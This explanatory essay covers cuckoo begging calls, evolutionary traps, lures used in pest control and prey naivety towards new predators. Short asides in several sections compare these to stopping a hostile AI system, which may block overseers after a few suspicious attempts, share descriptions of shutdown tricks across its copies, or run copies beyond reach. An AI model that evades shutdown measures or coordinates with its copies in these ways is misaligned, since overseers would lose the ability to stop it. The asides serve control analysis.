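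Reed warblers work so hard to feed a cuckoo chick because of its begging call, not its size alone. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a young cuckoo, and the warblers brought it much less food than they bring a cuckoo. A cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times a second, while a blackbird or thrush chick calls only about once. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a whole hungry brood about 3.6 times.

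The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. At ordinary warbler nests, cuckoo or brood calls also increased feeding, but the calls of one warbler chick did not. The sound of many chicks therefore made the parents work harder.

*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) describes how begging works in reed warblers and how the cuckoo exploits it. Parents judge how much food to bring by sight and sound. A lone cuckoo chick shows them only one open mouth instead of the usual several, and its rapid call may make up for this.

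The cuckoo chick's begging call is better understood as a convincing fake of a normal cue than as a supernormal stimulus, which is what biologists often call it. Davies notes that hosts feed a cuckoo at about the same rate as an average brood of their own, although they can work harder for a while if someone adds extra chicks. He suggests that a cuckoo that pushed them further might come to depend on a rate of feeding that they couldn't keep up. The call exploits a response that the parents can't safely drop, because warblers that ignored the sound of a hungry brood would lose their own young.

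Cuckoo chicks' begging calls don't make every bird species bring more food. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), Tian, Han and colleagues played these calls at the nests of barn swallows in northeastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallows as hosts. The researchers expected the swallows to bring more food, but males brought less. Females also brought less when they heard cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, but that doesn't easily explain why males also fed less than they did in silence. Earlier experiments that Tian and colleagues cite found that cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, a North American species. A trick developed against one target may therefore work on an unfamiliar one or backfire, and the person using it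 may not know which until they try it.

The chick also inherited the trick rather than having to invent it. The call evolved over many generations, as cuckoo chicks whose calls worked less well were less likely to survive.

### Why hosts reject eggs but seldom chicks

Hosts do defend themselves, mostly before the chick hatches. Many throw out eggs that look unlike their own. In response, cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble those of their usual hosts. They also lay in the afternoon, when the hosts are more likely to be away, and spend less than ten seconds at the nest.

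Rejecting a well-matched egg has a cost, because the host sometimes throws out the wrong one. Davies and his colleagues estimated the payoff to a reed warbler that normally lays four eggs, measured in its own eggs left to hatch and survive:

| Response to a suspicious egg | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg in the nest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept it | 0 | 4 |
| Reject it | 1.75 | 3.6 |

The cuckoo removes one egg when it lays, which leaves the warbler with three. A warbler that rejects picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and then loses everything. When it picks the right one, it breaks half an egg of its own on average and keeps 2.5, and 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. If *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection pays when

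1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*)

Reed warblers do better to reject a well-matched egg only when the probability that their nest has been parasitised, *p*, is above about 19%. Across Britain that probability is about 6%, so accepting the egg is usually the better policy. The birds accepted 97% of the well-matched model eggs that researchers gave them, and this policy suggests they were not simply failing to notice a fake.

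Reed warblers also reject eggs more readily when the risk from cuckoos seems higher. After researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56% of well-matched eggs. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos used 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 2% to 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected badly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behaviour.

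Other hosts reject foreign eggs more often. *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* reports that great reed warblers and Oriental reed warblers rejected blue model eggs at 44 of 56 nests. Experience may help some hosts. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* found that great reed warblers breeding for the first time rarely rejected foreign eggs, while older birds rejected them more often.

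Yet hosts that throw out odd eggs usually feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. They can still spot an odd egg after the chicks hatch. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports that the birds rejected model eggs in 82% of 17 tests at that stage.

Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). If a cuckoo lays an egg in a bird's first nest, the bird still sees its own eggs there and learns to accept both kinds. But a cuckoo chick is the only chick in the nest, so a bird that learned what its young look like from that first brood would recognize only cuckoos and reject its own chicks from then on.

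A simplified calculation shows when a bird would benefit from learning to recognize its chicks from its first brood. Let *q* be the chance that any nest contains a cuckoo chick. With probability *q*(1 − *q*), the bird learns from a cuckoo in its first nest and then rejects its own chicks in the next. If that brood is worth *B*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*)*B*. With the same probability, the bird learns from its own chicks and then rejects a cuckoo in the next nest. If the effort this saves is worth *b*, the expected gain is *q*(1 − *q*)*b*. Learning is therefore beneficial only if *b* is greater than *B*, however common cuckoos are. That is unlikely, because the bird's own eggs are already gone by the time it rejects the cuckoo, so it saves only time and energy.

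Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that this is the main reason. The model assumes that birds must learn to recognise intruders, but in many host species first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs. Some hosts do reject chicks. Researchers in Australia filmed small birds called gerygones throwing living cuckoo chicks out of the nest. In one of two studies, the gerygones did this soon after the cuckoo hatched and made no mistakes, though the sample was small. Grim also notes that in many studies researchers stopped watching before the chicks left the nest and could have missed later rejection.

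He favours an extension of the rare enemy effect. A host that is good at removing cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so it is unlikely to evolve the ability to recognise one. The gerygones fit this pattern because they accept cuckoo eggs in nature and therefore often face the chicks. An AI system could develop a similar weakness if its input filter stops nearly every attack, because the rest of the system would get little practice with the ones that get through.

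Of all the cases here, the cuckoo comes closest to controlling a whole animal, because it diverts weeks of the host's work. Although the chick controls its hosts' feeding, their defences against cuckoos still work, and reed warblers with young in the nest will attack an adult cuckoo that comes near.

### Images evolved to excite a monkey's neurons

Tinbergen had to guess which features would excite an animal. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a computer to search for them, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial input. Their generative network, a program trained on more than a million photographs, turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. Electrodes recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys.

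The search began with 40 meaningless grey textures. A monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while the computer recorded how strongly the neuron fired. The computer kept the ten lists of numbers whose pictures had made the neuron fire most strongly. It then made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering lists from that round, favouring those that had worked best. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, or 10,000 presentations, over one to three hours.

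The neurons' responses to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments across six monkeys. But the strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed significantly in only 25 of the 46, and the evolved pictures produced the stronger response in 24 of those. Most experiments also used a fairly small set of natural pictures, so an untested photograph may have produced a stronger response. The researchers could check this more thoroughly in an artificial network, where most evolved pictures produced stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million natural images.

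The search needed only a score for each attempt, not knowledge of how the neurons were connected. Carlini's remark that gradient descent is basically the only way to generate adversarial examples therefore doesn't hold for every kind of input found by search. But Ponce and colleagues got their score from an electrode inside the brain, and the monkey did nothing to resist thousands of attempts. Someone trying to stop a hostile AI system might see only its outward behaviour, and the system could block them after a few suspicious failures.

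A strong input also doesn't have to look bizarre. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once on the same neurons, one using a generator of abstract textures and the other a generator of realistic objects. At one recording site, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird on grass, and both images drew about the same response. The images shared a curved edge, which in the second was the bird's neck.

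The choice of generator still limited what a search could find. In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the texture search succeeded in 67 of 106 sessions and the object search in 65. In the primary visual cortex, which handles simpler features, the texture search succeeded in all ten sessions and the object search in none.

Neither experiment tested whether the pictures could make a monkey do anything. The animals only had to keep their eyes on a point while the pictures appeared. Ponce and colleagues could make a neuron fire strongly within a few hours, but the length of each session still depended on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking.

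## Field records of evolutionary traps and their use in pest control

A male butterfly that courts a striped drum wastes a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, an animal that responds to the wrong thing can die or lose its young, and people sometimes cause this on purpose.

### What biologists count as a trap

Before calling something an evolutionary trap, a biologist has to show that animals are attracted to a bad option, that choosing it harms them, and that a better option is available. Robertson and Blumstein point out that an animal in a poor habitat with nowhere else to go is only making the best of a bad situation. Biologists call a trap an equal-preference trap if animals can't tell the bad option from the good one, and a severe trap if they prefer the bad one.

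Few field studies meet this standard. Robertson and Blumstein's search found 594 papers, of which 43 showed both things in species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. Those 43 covered 100 species. The search also included every paper that cited, or was cited by, three central works on the subject, so the other 551 weren't all failed attempts to find a trap.

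About half of the trapped species are threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals. Traps may be driving these species towards extinction, but Robertson and Blumstein say scientists may also find more traps among rare animals because they like to study them.

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, pooled the 27 papers with suitable figures from a similar search. Trapped animals did worse than others by an average of 1.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7), a large effect. However, the pool included only papers that had already shown harm, so the average doesn't measure how often misleading cues cause harm.

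The three researchers also conclude that stronger preferences for a bad option lead to worse outcomes. The evidence for this is weaker, because the confidence intervals for severe and equal-preference traps overlap. Their data better support the related claim that traps in which the bad option had become more attractive did significantly more damage than traps that arose in other ways.

### Beetles on beer bottles

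In September 1981 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded short brown beer bottles, known as stubbies. They put four of these bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). The beetles left only when the researchers removed them. Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that one male kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals, and that a dead male covered in ants lay about an inch from the same bottle.

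Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in small bumps. The beer bottles, known as stubbies, were larger and about the same colour, with dimples near the base that reflected light in a similar way. The males ignored bottles of other colours, although accounts differ on whether these were green beer bottles or wine bottles in another shade of brown. Robertson and colleagues infer that a bottle must have a suitable size, colour and texture to attract males, and that exaggerating one cue doesn't make up for lacking another.

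Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, report Allen Sundholm's observation that males fly to females releasing pheromones, which are chemical signals between members of a species. Empty bottles release no pheromones, so scent may not have been necessary to attract males to them. Bellamy and Weir also split the beetle into two species, so older accounts may use the wrong name.

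Accounts of the beetles usually say the problem was solved. According to KUNC, brewers switched to smooth glass after hearing that their bottles were harming the beetle population, and the beetles lost interest. Robertson and Blumstein also credit the new design with eliminating the trap. Removing the bumps should have worked if the males do need every cue.

But neither account gives a count of beetles before or after the change. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* notes that nobody had studied whether the bottles affected the population. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) reports that others have documented the behaviour since 1981, though some may have found old bottles. Gwynne and Rentz's test also compared bottles with other bottles, not with live females. The beetles are good evidence that a fake can hold an animal's attention until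 it dies, but weaker evidence of how this affected the species.

### Mayflies on roads and solar panels

Adult mayflies live only briefly and need to lay their eggs on water, which they find by the polarised light it reflects. Sunlight vibrates in many directions, but light reflected from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. For most of the mayflies' history, such a surface was almost always water.

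*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six mayfly species swarming, mating and laying eggs on a dry road beside a stream near Budapest. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any that she lays on asphalt die.

To find the cue, the researchers put sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess alone didn't attract them. In a test with another species, 241 landed on the shiny black plastic and only one on matt black cloth, so darkness alone didn't attract them either. Only the shiny black plastic strongly polarised light as water does.

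Artificial surfaces can also polarise light more strongly than water does. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of roughly 30% to 80% polarisation for natural water and as much as 95% to 100% for some artificial surfaces. Solar panels are a growing problem because they are smooth, dark and often very large.

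White lines make solar panels much less attractive to insects. Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels* summarises experiments that Gábor Horváth and colleagues published in 2010. A shiny black surface caught 16.7 times as many mayflies per square metre as one with a white grid. The difference between two real solar panels was smaller, at 6.6 times, and the white lines reduced the panel's performance by about 1.8%. The experiments counted the insects that came but did not measure how many eggs they lost.

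Forgan and colleagues tested why the lines work, using trays of oil beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. Painting 2.2% of a black tray white cut the catch of long-legged flies by an average of 57.6%. It made no difference whether the lines divided the black area into separate pieces, so these flies seem to judge a surface by how much of it polarises light. So little paint may have had such a large effect because the trays stood half a metre apart and the flies could choose the best of several. Other flies responded to the layout of the lines, but not consistently. The researchers caught too few mayflies to test them.

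In *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) tested a different remedy, the anti-reflective coatings that manufacturers use to make panels more efficient. The coatings deterred horseflies in sunny weather and made no difference to midges, but under overcast skies mayflies preferred the coated panels to the shiny ones.

### Turtles and lamps

Sea turtles hatch on beaches at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark coast this is the sea, which reflects the glow of the sky, but near a hotel or a street it may be a lamp. Hatchlings that crawl inland die from exhaustion, dehydration, predators or human activity. The lamps also keep adult females away from beaches that would otherwise suit their eggs.

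In the early 2000s, Florida's wildlife agency began promoting lamps that emit longer wavelengths, which turtles don't see, and shades that direct light downwards. More than 83 coastal municipalities adopted its recommendations, and a power company refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein report a 100-fold increase in green turtle nests, which they attribute to these changes "and other conservation efforts". The lamps probably account for only a small part of the increase. Green turtles take decades to mature, so few of the hatchlings that the new lamps saved could have been nesting by 2014, when the review that Robertson and Blumstein cite was published.

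In all three cases, people tried to remove the trap by changing the bottle, the panel or the lamp. The animals stayed as easy to fool as before, and a new product with the same cue could catch them again. AI developers can also change the system that responds to the cue.

### Traps that people set on purpose

Pest controllers use evolutionary traps to cause the harm that conservationists try to prevent. Their work is the closest animal parallel to controlling an AI system with a trick, because they choose the cue deliberately and need the result to last. The parallel is imperfect because pest controllers are more capable than the animals they trap.

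One of the largest successes was a campaign that removed over 230,000 feral goats from three Galápagos islands. Robertson and colleagues report that ground hunters removed 84% of the goats and aerial hunters another 15%. That would leave about 1%, or some 2,300 animals. Earlier campaigns had failed at this stage because the last goats are hard to find, and a few survivors can rebuild the population.

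Hunters had already shot most of the goats, and they used the animals' sociability to find the rest. They caught female goats, fitted them with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" found other goats by sight and smell and joined them. Hunters then tracked the collars, shot the goats around them and repeated the process. Some males stayed wary, so the team sterilised Judas goats and gave them hormone implants that kept them in heat. These "Mata Hari goats" drew the males out of hiding, and the campaign eventually killed every goat. The trick only helped hunters find the goats, and they still had to shoot them.

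On Guam, pest controllers kill brown tree snakes, an invasive species, with dead baby mice containing acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common painkiller that is poisonous to the snakes. The bait looks and smells like food, and the snakes don't detect the poison. Robertson and colleagues call baits placed on the ground effective at reducing snake numbers, but give no figures. These baits missed snakes that spent more time in the treetops, so the controllers also dropped baits from helicopters.

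Insects respond to more precise cues. Female moths release a sex pheromone that males follow upwind, and chemists can copy it. Pest controllers can put the copy in a trap or beside a poison to lure males and kill them. In mating disruption, growers instead release so much synthetic pheromone that males have trouble finding females.

A simple calculation shows how mating disruption can work. Suppose there are 99 dispensers for every female, each smelling exactly like her, and a male has time to follow ten trails at random. His chance of reaching a female is

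1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If females become ten times as common and the number of dispensers stays the same, his chance rises to about 62%. The method should therefore work best when the pest is rare, which is when hunting is hardest. Real mating disruption is more complicated, partly because constant exposure can also dull a male's sense of smell.

Other methods interfere with an animal's senses or turn its behaviour against its own species. Some chemicals keep a mosquito's carbon dioxide sensors firing so long that she can't find people by their breath. Adding cane toad toxin to a pond makes cane toad tadpoles eat as many cane toad eggs and hatchlings as they can. Tadpoles probably evolved this response to get rid of competitors, and the extra toxin makes it disastrously strong.

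Lures can also catch the wrong animals. KUNC reported that hummingbirds in the American Midwest mistook red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died when they touched them, until the manufacturer changed the colour. Sex pheromones largely avoid this problem because they are often specific to one species. A trick for stopping a hostile AI system would need to be similarly specific, or it could also stop other systems that people depend on, especially if those systems had learned the same cues.

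### How the targets escape

Rats are the classic example of a pest that learns. A rat usually eats only a little of a new food. If it falls ill soon afterwards, it associates the illness with the taste and avoids that food from then on. This is called bait shyness. A rat that survives a small dose of a fast poison therefore learns to avoid the bait. Many modern rat poisons prevent blood from clotting and take days to make the rat ill, so it doesn't connect the illness with the food and keeps eating.

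Other pests escape by evolving. After years of sweet poisoned baits, some populations of German cockroaches evolved to avoid glucose, because it now triggers the nerve cells that detect bitter tastes. In Japan, tea growers used one component of the smaller tea tortrix moth's pheromone to disrupt its mating. After more than a decade, males in some places could find females despite it, but a more complete copy of the natural pheromone disrupted mating again.

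Evolution isn't always this quick. Robertson and colleagues mention that North American red-legged frogs took 70 years to evolve to avoid an introduced bullfrog that harmed their tadpoles.

A trap can also become less effective without any animal learning or evolving. Suppose 5% of a population of 1,000 never go near a trap, and it catches 30% of the rest each night. After ten nights, about 77 animals will be left. Around 50 of them will be trap-shy, so trap-shy animals will make up 65% of the population instead of 5%. On the next night the trap will catch only about 10% of those left. A pest controller who judged the trap by its first few nights would badly overestimate its chance of wiping out the population.

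Likewise, an attack that works on 95% of AI systems may fail on the few that matter most, particularly if developers have already withdrawn or fixed the ones that were easy to fool.

Robertson and colleagues suggest several ways to slow escape. A trap can combine several cues, so that an animal that stops responding to one still responds to the others. Controllers can vary the cue between places and times, or target behaviour closely tied to survival or reproduction, because such behaviour tends to vary less between individuals. They can also save the strongest trap for the stage that decides the outcome, as the goat hunters did.

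### What the successful campaigns had in common

Successful pest controllers usually know which cue their target follows. To protect maize in Africa, researchers first identified the plant scents that attract stem-boring moths. They then looked for plants that gave off the most of these scents but were poor food for the larvae, so that farmers could grow them around the crop to draw the moths away. Knowing the cue helps most when the animal must respond to it to survive or breed. Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, reports a prediction by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih that animals are less likely to reject a trap that resembles such a cue. For example, goats could escape Judas goats by avoiding all other goats, but then they couldn't breed.

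Researchers and pest controllers can also try many times. Kriska and colleagues could change the plastic sheets each evening without making the mayflies wary. When the snake baits missed the treetops, the controllers could try again from a helicopter. Someone who hopes to stop a dangerous AI system might be able to practise in the same way on a copy of it. Without a copy, they might not be able to test a method before they needed it to work.

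Most pest control can tolerate some escapes, because a farmer who loses a tenth of a crop to moths may still have a good year. The Galápagos campaign had to remove every goat, which took helicopters, guns and two kinds of trap. A trick for shutting down a dangerous AI system would likewise have to reach every copy.

Finally, the targets rarely pass on a useful warning. A male moth that wastes the night on a dispenser doesn't tell other males, so pest controllers can use the same lure thousands of times. The lure would stop working if each victim could describe it to the rest. Copies of an AI system could share such a description in seconds if they had a way to communicate.

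## Surveys of prey that do not recognise new predators

Someone trying to stop a hostile AI system by surprise might get only one attempt, unlike a pest controller, who can try another bait if the first fails. Evidence on first encounters between animals is plentiful because people have introduced predators to places where the local prey had never met anything like them. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to trace. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, explain that these traits left it extremely vulnerable to introduced mammals and put its population at 126 birds.

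### Four ways to fail against a new predator

Prey naivety covers several different failures. Peter Banks and Chris Dickman described three of them in 2007, and later work added overreaction:

- **No recognition.** The prey doesn't treat the predator as a threat and does nothing.
- **Wrong response.** The prey recognises the threat but does something unhelpful, such as freezing when the predator hunts by scent.
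- **Right response, but not good enough.** The prey runs away, for example, and the predator outruns it.
- **Overreaction.** The prey hides for longer than it needs to and loses time for feeding.

A trickster has complete surprise only when the target fails to recognise the threat, because the target then has no reason to look for a trick. A wrong response can be nearly as useful if the trickster can predict it, but the target now knows something is happening. If the target responds correctly and still loses, the other side has won by strength or speed, which a weaker party can't count on. Overreaction is more useful for stopping a system than for steering it. Anyone could interrupt an AI system that halted whenever it met something unfamiliar, but its developers would soon find it too annoying to use and make it less cautious.

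Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, tested whether hard clams from New Jersey recognise native and non-native crabs as predators. These clams burrow deeper when they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. Each clam spent a week in a tank with a caged crab or with no crab. The clams burrowed deepest near the native blue crab. Near the Asian shore crab, first seen in the area 25 to 30 years earlier, they burrowed no deeper than they did with no crab. Near the European green crab, present in New Jersey since 1817, they burrowed to a depth in between, which didn't differ reliably from their depth near either of the other crabs.

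The researchers then let shore crabs hunt for 24 hours. The crabs ate twice as many clams at the shallow depth as at 2.3 centimetres, the depth clams chose near blue crabs.

The shore crab was itself partly naive. When it smelled an adult blue crab, it fed less but kept moving about, while green crabs and young blue crabs stayed still most of the time. In a test in open water, predators ate every tethered shore crab within a day, but only one crab of each of the other species. The test used just 11 crabs, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how an invader whose prey don't recognise it can also fail to recognise its own predators in the same place.

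### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Pälvi Salo and colleagues (2007) analysed field experiments in which researchers removed predators or kept them out, then compared the numbers of prey. Predators that people had introduced (alien predators) had about twice the effect of native ones. Salo (2009), in *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators*, adds that Australian studies produced most of this difference. To Salo's surprise, the effect was stronger on mainlands than on islands, but all the mainland experiments with alien predators came from Australia. Paolucci and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of predators and plant-eaters worldwide and also found that alien species did more harm than native ones.

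Heavy losses don't prove that the prey were naive, though. Cats reached Macquarie Island soon after its discovery in 1810, and the island's parakeet survived alongside them for decades. People introduced wekas, which are large predatory birds, in 1872 and rabbits in 1879. The cats and wekas multiplied by eating the rabbits, and the parakeet was extinct by 1890. Salo rightly presents this as a case of a harmful alien predator, but the cats had lost any advantage from being unfamiliar long before the parakeet died out.

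Researchers test whether prey are naive by measuring how they respond to a predator's cue. They usually report the average response with the cue minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* pools 274 studies of marine snails and bivalves. The defensive response was 1.01 standard deviations for native predators and 0.25 for non-native ones. If the responses follow bell curves, about 84% of animals that detect a native predator defend themselves more than the average undisturbed animal does. For a non-native predator the figure is about 60%, where 50% would mean no response. The non-native group included only three predator species, two of them crabs, so this gap may not apply to other invaders.

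The broadest survey, *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020), seems to disagree with the most critical one. It pooled 40 studies and found that prey were naive towards alien predators in the sea and in fresh water but not on land. Naivety was strongest where the new predator had no local relative in the same genus. It also faded with time, and prey were estimated to need around 200 generations to start defending themselves.

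Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, found no naivety towards introduced predators. They pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies, covering 36 species of small mammal and the scents of 18 medium-sized predators. The response was 0.6 standard deviations for both native and introduced predators, and the number of generations since first contact made no difference. Wooster and colleagues (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, reach a similar conclusion about foxes.

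Much of the disagreement comes from which animals each survey included. Wallach and colleagues chose wild populations that were already living with the predator, while earlier surveys also included prey that had never met it. This choice suits a test of whether naivety lasts, but it leaves out prey the predator had already wiped out. If four of ten species fail to recognise a new predator and die out, a later survey will find six species, all wary. Wallach and colleagues accept that short-term naivety is real and may have contributed to past extinctions. Their results are good evidence that survivors become wary, but they don't show how many prey were wary at the start.

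Wariness of a scent is also a limited test, since an animal may recognise a predator and still respond badly. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) found that native mammals consistently recognised feral cats, but in four of the seven available studies they responded by taking more risks.

### Why lakes and islands suffer most

In 2006 the ecologists Cox and Lima proposed that isolation explains why some places suffer so much from new predators. Animals have spread repeatedly between connected continents and through connected seas over millions of years, so prey there have met many types of predator and a newcomer is seldom entirely new to them. Lakes, rivers and islands are more isolated. Lake Victoria's cichlid fish had lived for tens of thousands of years without large fish-eating fish when people introduced the Nile perch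 in the 1950s. About 40% of the lake's own cichlid species disappeared within two decades, though few researchers have tested how much of this was due to naivety.

The same idea could explain why Australia stands out in Salo's analysis. It is a continent, but it was isolated for so long that its marsupials did not face placental carnivores, the group that includes dogs and cats, until people brought them.

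The pooled studies support Cox and Lima's predictions for fresh water and land, but not for the sea. Cox and Lima expected little naivety among marine prey, but Anton and colleagues found naivety there too. Papacostas and Freestone suggest that the original argument relied too much on open-ocean species. Animals that live along a coast may be more isolated than they appear.

### Whether resemblance to a known predator helps

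Cox and Lima expected prey to cope with a new predator of a familiar "archetype". They defined an archetype as a set of predators that the same defences work against, which makes the prediction nearly true by definition. To make the prediction testable, they suggested treating each family of predators, such as cats or dogs, as a separate archetype.

Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017), in *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, tested this on garden skinks (small lizards) in Sydney. Australia has had its own rats for over a million years, and the introduced black rat closely resembles one of them. The researchers removed black rats from four sites for 18 months and left them at four others. They caught about half as many skinks where the rats remained. The effect size was 0.92, just above Salo's range of 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and well below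 the 1.22 to 3.05 for alien ones. In New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without mammalian predators, a skink of similar size became 30 times as numerous after rat control. The comparison fits the resemblance idea, although the Sydney result comes from eight sites and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Training can produce the same pattern. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) describes an experiment in which wallabies that had learned to fear a fox also responded to a cat, which has a similar face, but not to a goat.

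Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, compared the chemicals in the urine, droppings and bedding of four placental and three marsupial predators. The two groups smelled quite different, which could explain why Australian prey fail to recognise the placental newcomers. No one has found a single chemical that frightens every prey animal, so there may be no smell common to all meat-eaters that prey could use to detect a new predator.

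But Australian bush rats don't avoid the smell of dog droppings, even though the analysis found no difference between dog droppings and those of dingoes, which have been in Australia for about 4,000 years. If resemblance to a familiar predator's smell were enough to cause avoidance, the rats should have stayed away. They may recognise the smell but have too little to fear from dogs to give up a meal, which would be consistent with signal detection theory. The analysis also used only three to nine samples of each type per species, so it may have missed a difference that rats can smell.

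Wallach and colleagues found that a new predator's resemblance to local ones had no effect on how wary prey were, whether they measured resemblance by ancestry or by size, diet and way of hunting. The prey they studied had already lived with the new predator, so the finding does not show whether resemblance helps at the first meeting, before prey have had a chance to learn.

### Whether experience of many predators helps

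Daniel Blumstein's multi-predator hypothesis, published in 2006, predicts that prey will keep their response to a predator that has disappeared as long as others remain. Most prey have several predators, and an animal that avoids snakes but ignores eagles will probably not live long, so selection should link the defences. Tammar wallabies on Australian islands fit this prediction. They still responded to mammalian predators on islands that had other kinds of predator, but quickly lost this ability on islands with no predators at all.

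This hypothesis is about predators that the prey's ancestors knew. Carthey and Blumstein list it as an open question whether prey with many enemies will also recognise an entirely new one, although people sometimes stretch the hypothesis to say they will. Bandicoots, which are small marsupials, give a reason to doubt that claim.

Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, asked people living beside national parks in Sydney how often bandicoots dug holes in their gardens at night. Their analysis covered 197 gardens. Dog owners were more than twice as likely as other residents to see fresh holes rarely or never, but owning a cat made no difference. Most of the dogs slept indoors, so they probably weren't chasing the bandicoots away. Carthey and Banks suggest that the bandicoots had learned or evolved to fear dogs over thousands of years of living with dingoes,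 but did not yet fear cats, which arrived about 150 years ago. However, cats roam, so a garden may be just as dangerous to bandicoots even if its owner has no cat.

Tasmania makes a useful comparison because dingoes never lived there. Hakai Magazine reports that when the researchers repeated the survey in Hobart, dogs did nothing to keep bandicoots out of gardens. Tasmanian bandicoots live with Tasmanian devils, eagles and owls, but had not learned from these predators to avoid dogs. Together, the two surveys are good evidence that Sydney's bandicoots avoid dogs because of exposure to dingoes, though the two cities differ in other ways too.

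At least part of this recognition seems to be inherited. Wildlife Australia's *Naive Bilbies Sniff Out Canine Foe* describes bilbies, another small marsupial, that had never met a mammalian predator. They were warier of leaving their burrows when dog droppings were outside, but they came out fully when the droppings were from cats or rabbits.

Varied experience therefore helps prey most when it includes something like the new threat. Likewise, training an AI system on many kinds of attack may protect it against similar attacks but leave it open to one that has little in common with any of them.

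### Using an unfamiliar enemy on purpose

People who release one species to control another have sometimes exploited the prey's naivety, intentionally or not. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) cites analyses of past releases in which an enemy was 75% more likely to suppress a pest if the two had no shared history. Other researchers dispute how much better these new pairings are.

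Twining and colleagues' own example is the North American grey squirrel, which spread through Ireland while the pine marten, a native predator, was rare. The marten began to recover after it gained legal protection. Between 2007 and 2019, its Irish range grew by 205%, while the grey squirrel's shrank by 41%. Grey squirrels disappeared from 85% of the map squares they had shared with martens in 2007. The native red squirrel, which evolved alongside martens, expanded its range by 52%. Twining and colleagues attribute this largely to the grey squirrel's naivety. The maps fit that explanation, but they can't distinguish naivety from other reasons a grey squirrel might be easier to catch.

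Like a badly chosen lure, an unfamiliar predator can harm the wrong target. People brought stoats and their relatives to New Zealand to control rabbits, which had evolved with such predators in Europe. The introduction was disastrous for native wildlife that had evolved without them.

### How fast prey lose and regain recognition

Recognition can disappear within a few decades and sometimes comes back much faster. The cases below come mostly from Wallach and colleagues' review:

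| Prey | What changed | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern quolls | Lived on an island without dingoes or cats | 13 years | Reacted less to the scent of both |
| Tammar wallabies | Lived in New Zealand without predators | 130 years | No longer adjusted their vigilance to the size of the group |
| Brushtail possums | Moved to an area with cats | 12 months | Avoided cat urine |
| Burrowing bettongs | Lived with cats in semi-captivity | 18 months | Became warier |
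| Moose | Wolves and bears returned after decades | Within one generation | Became wary again |
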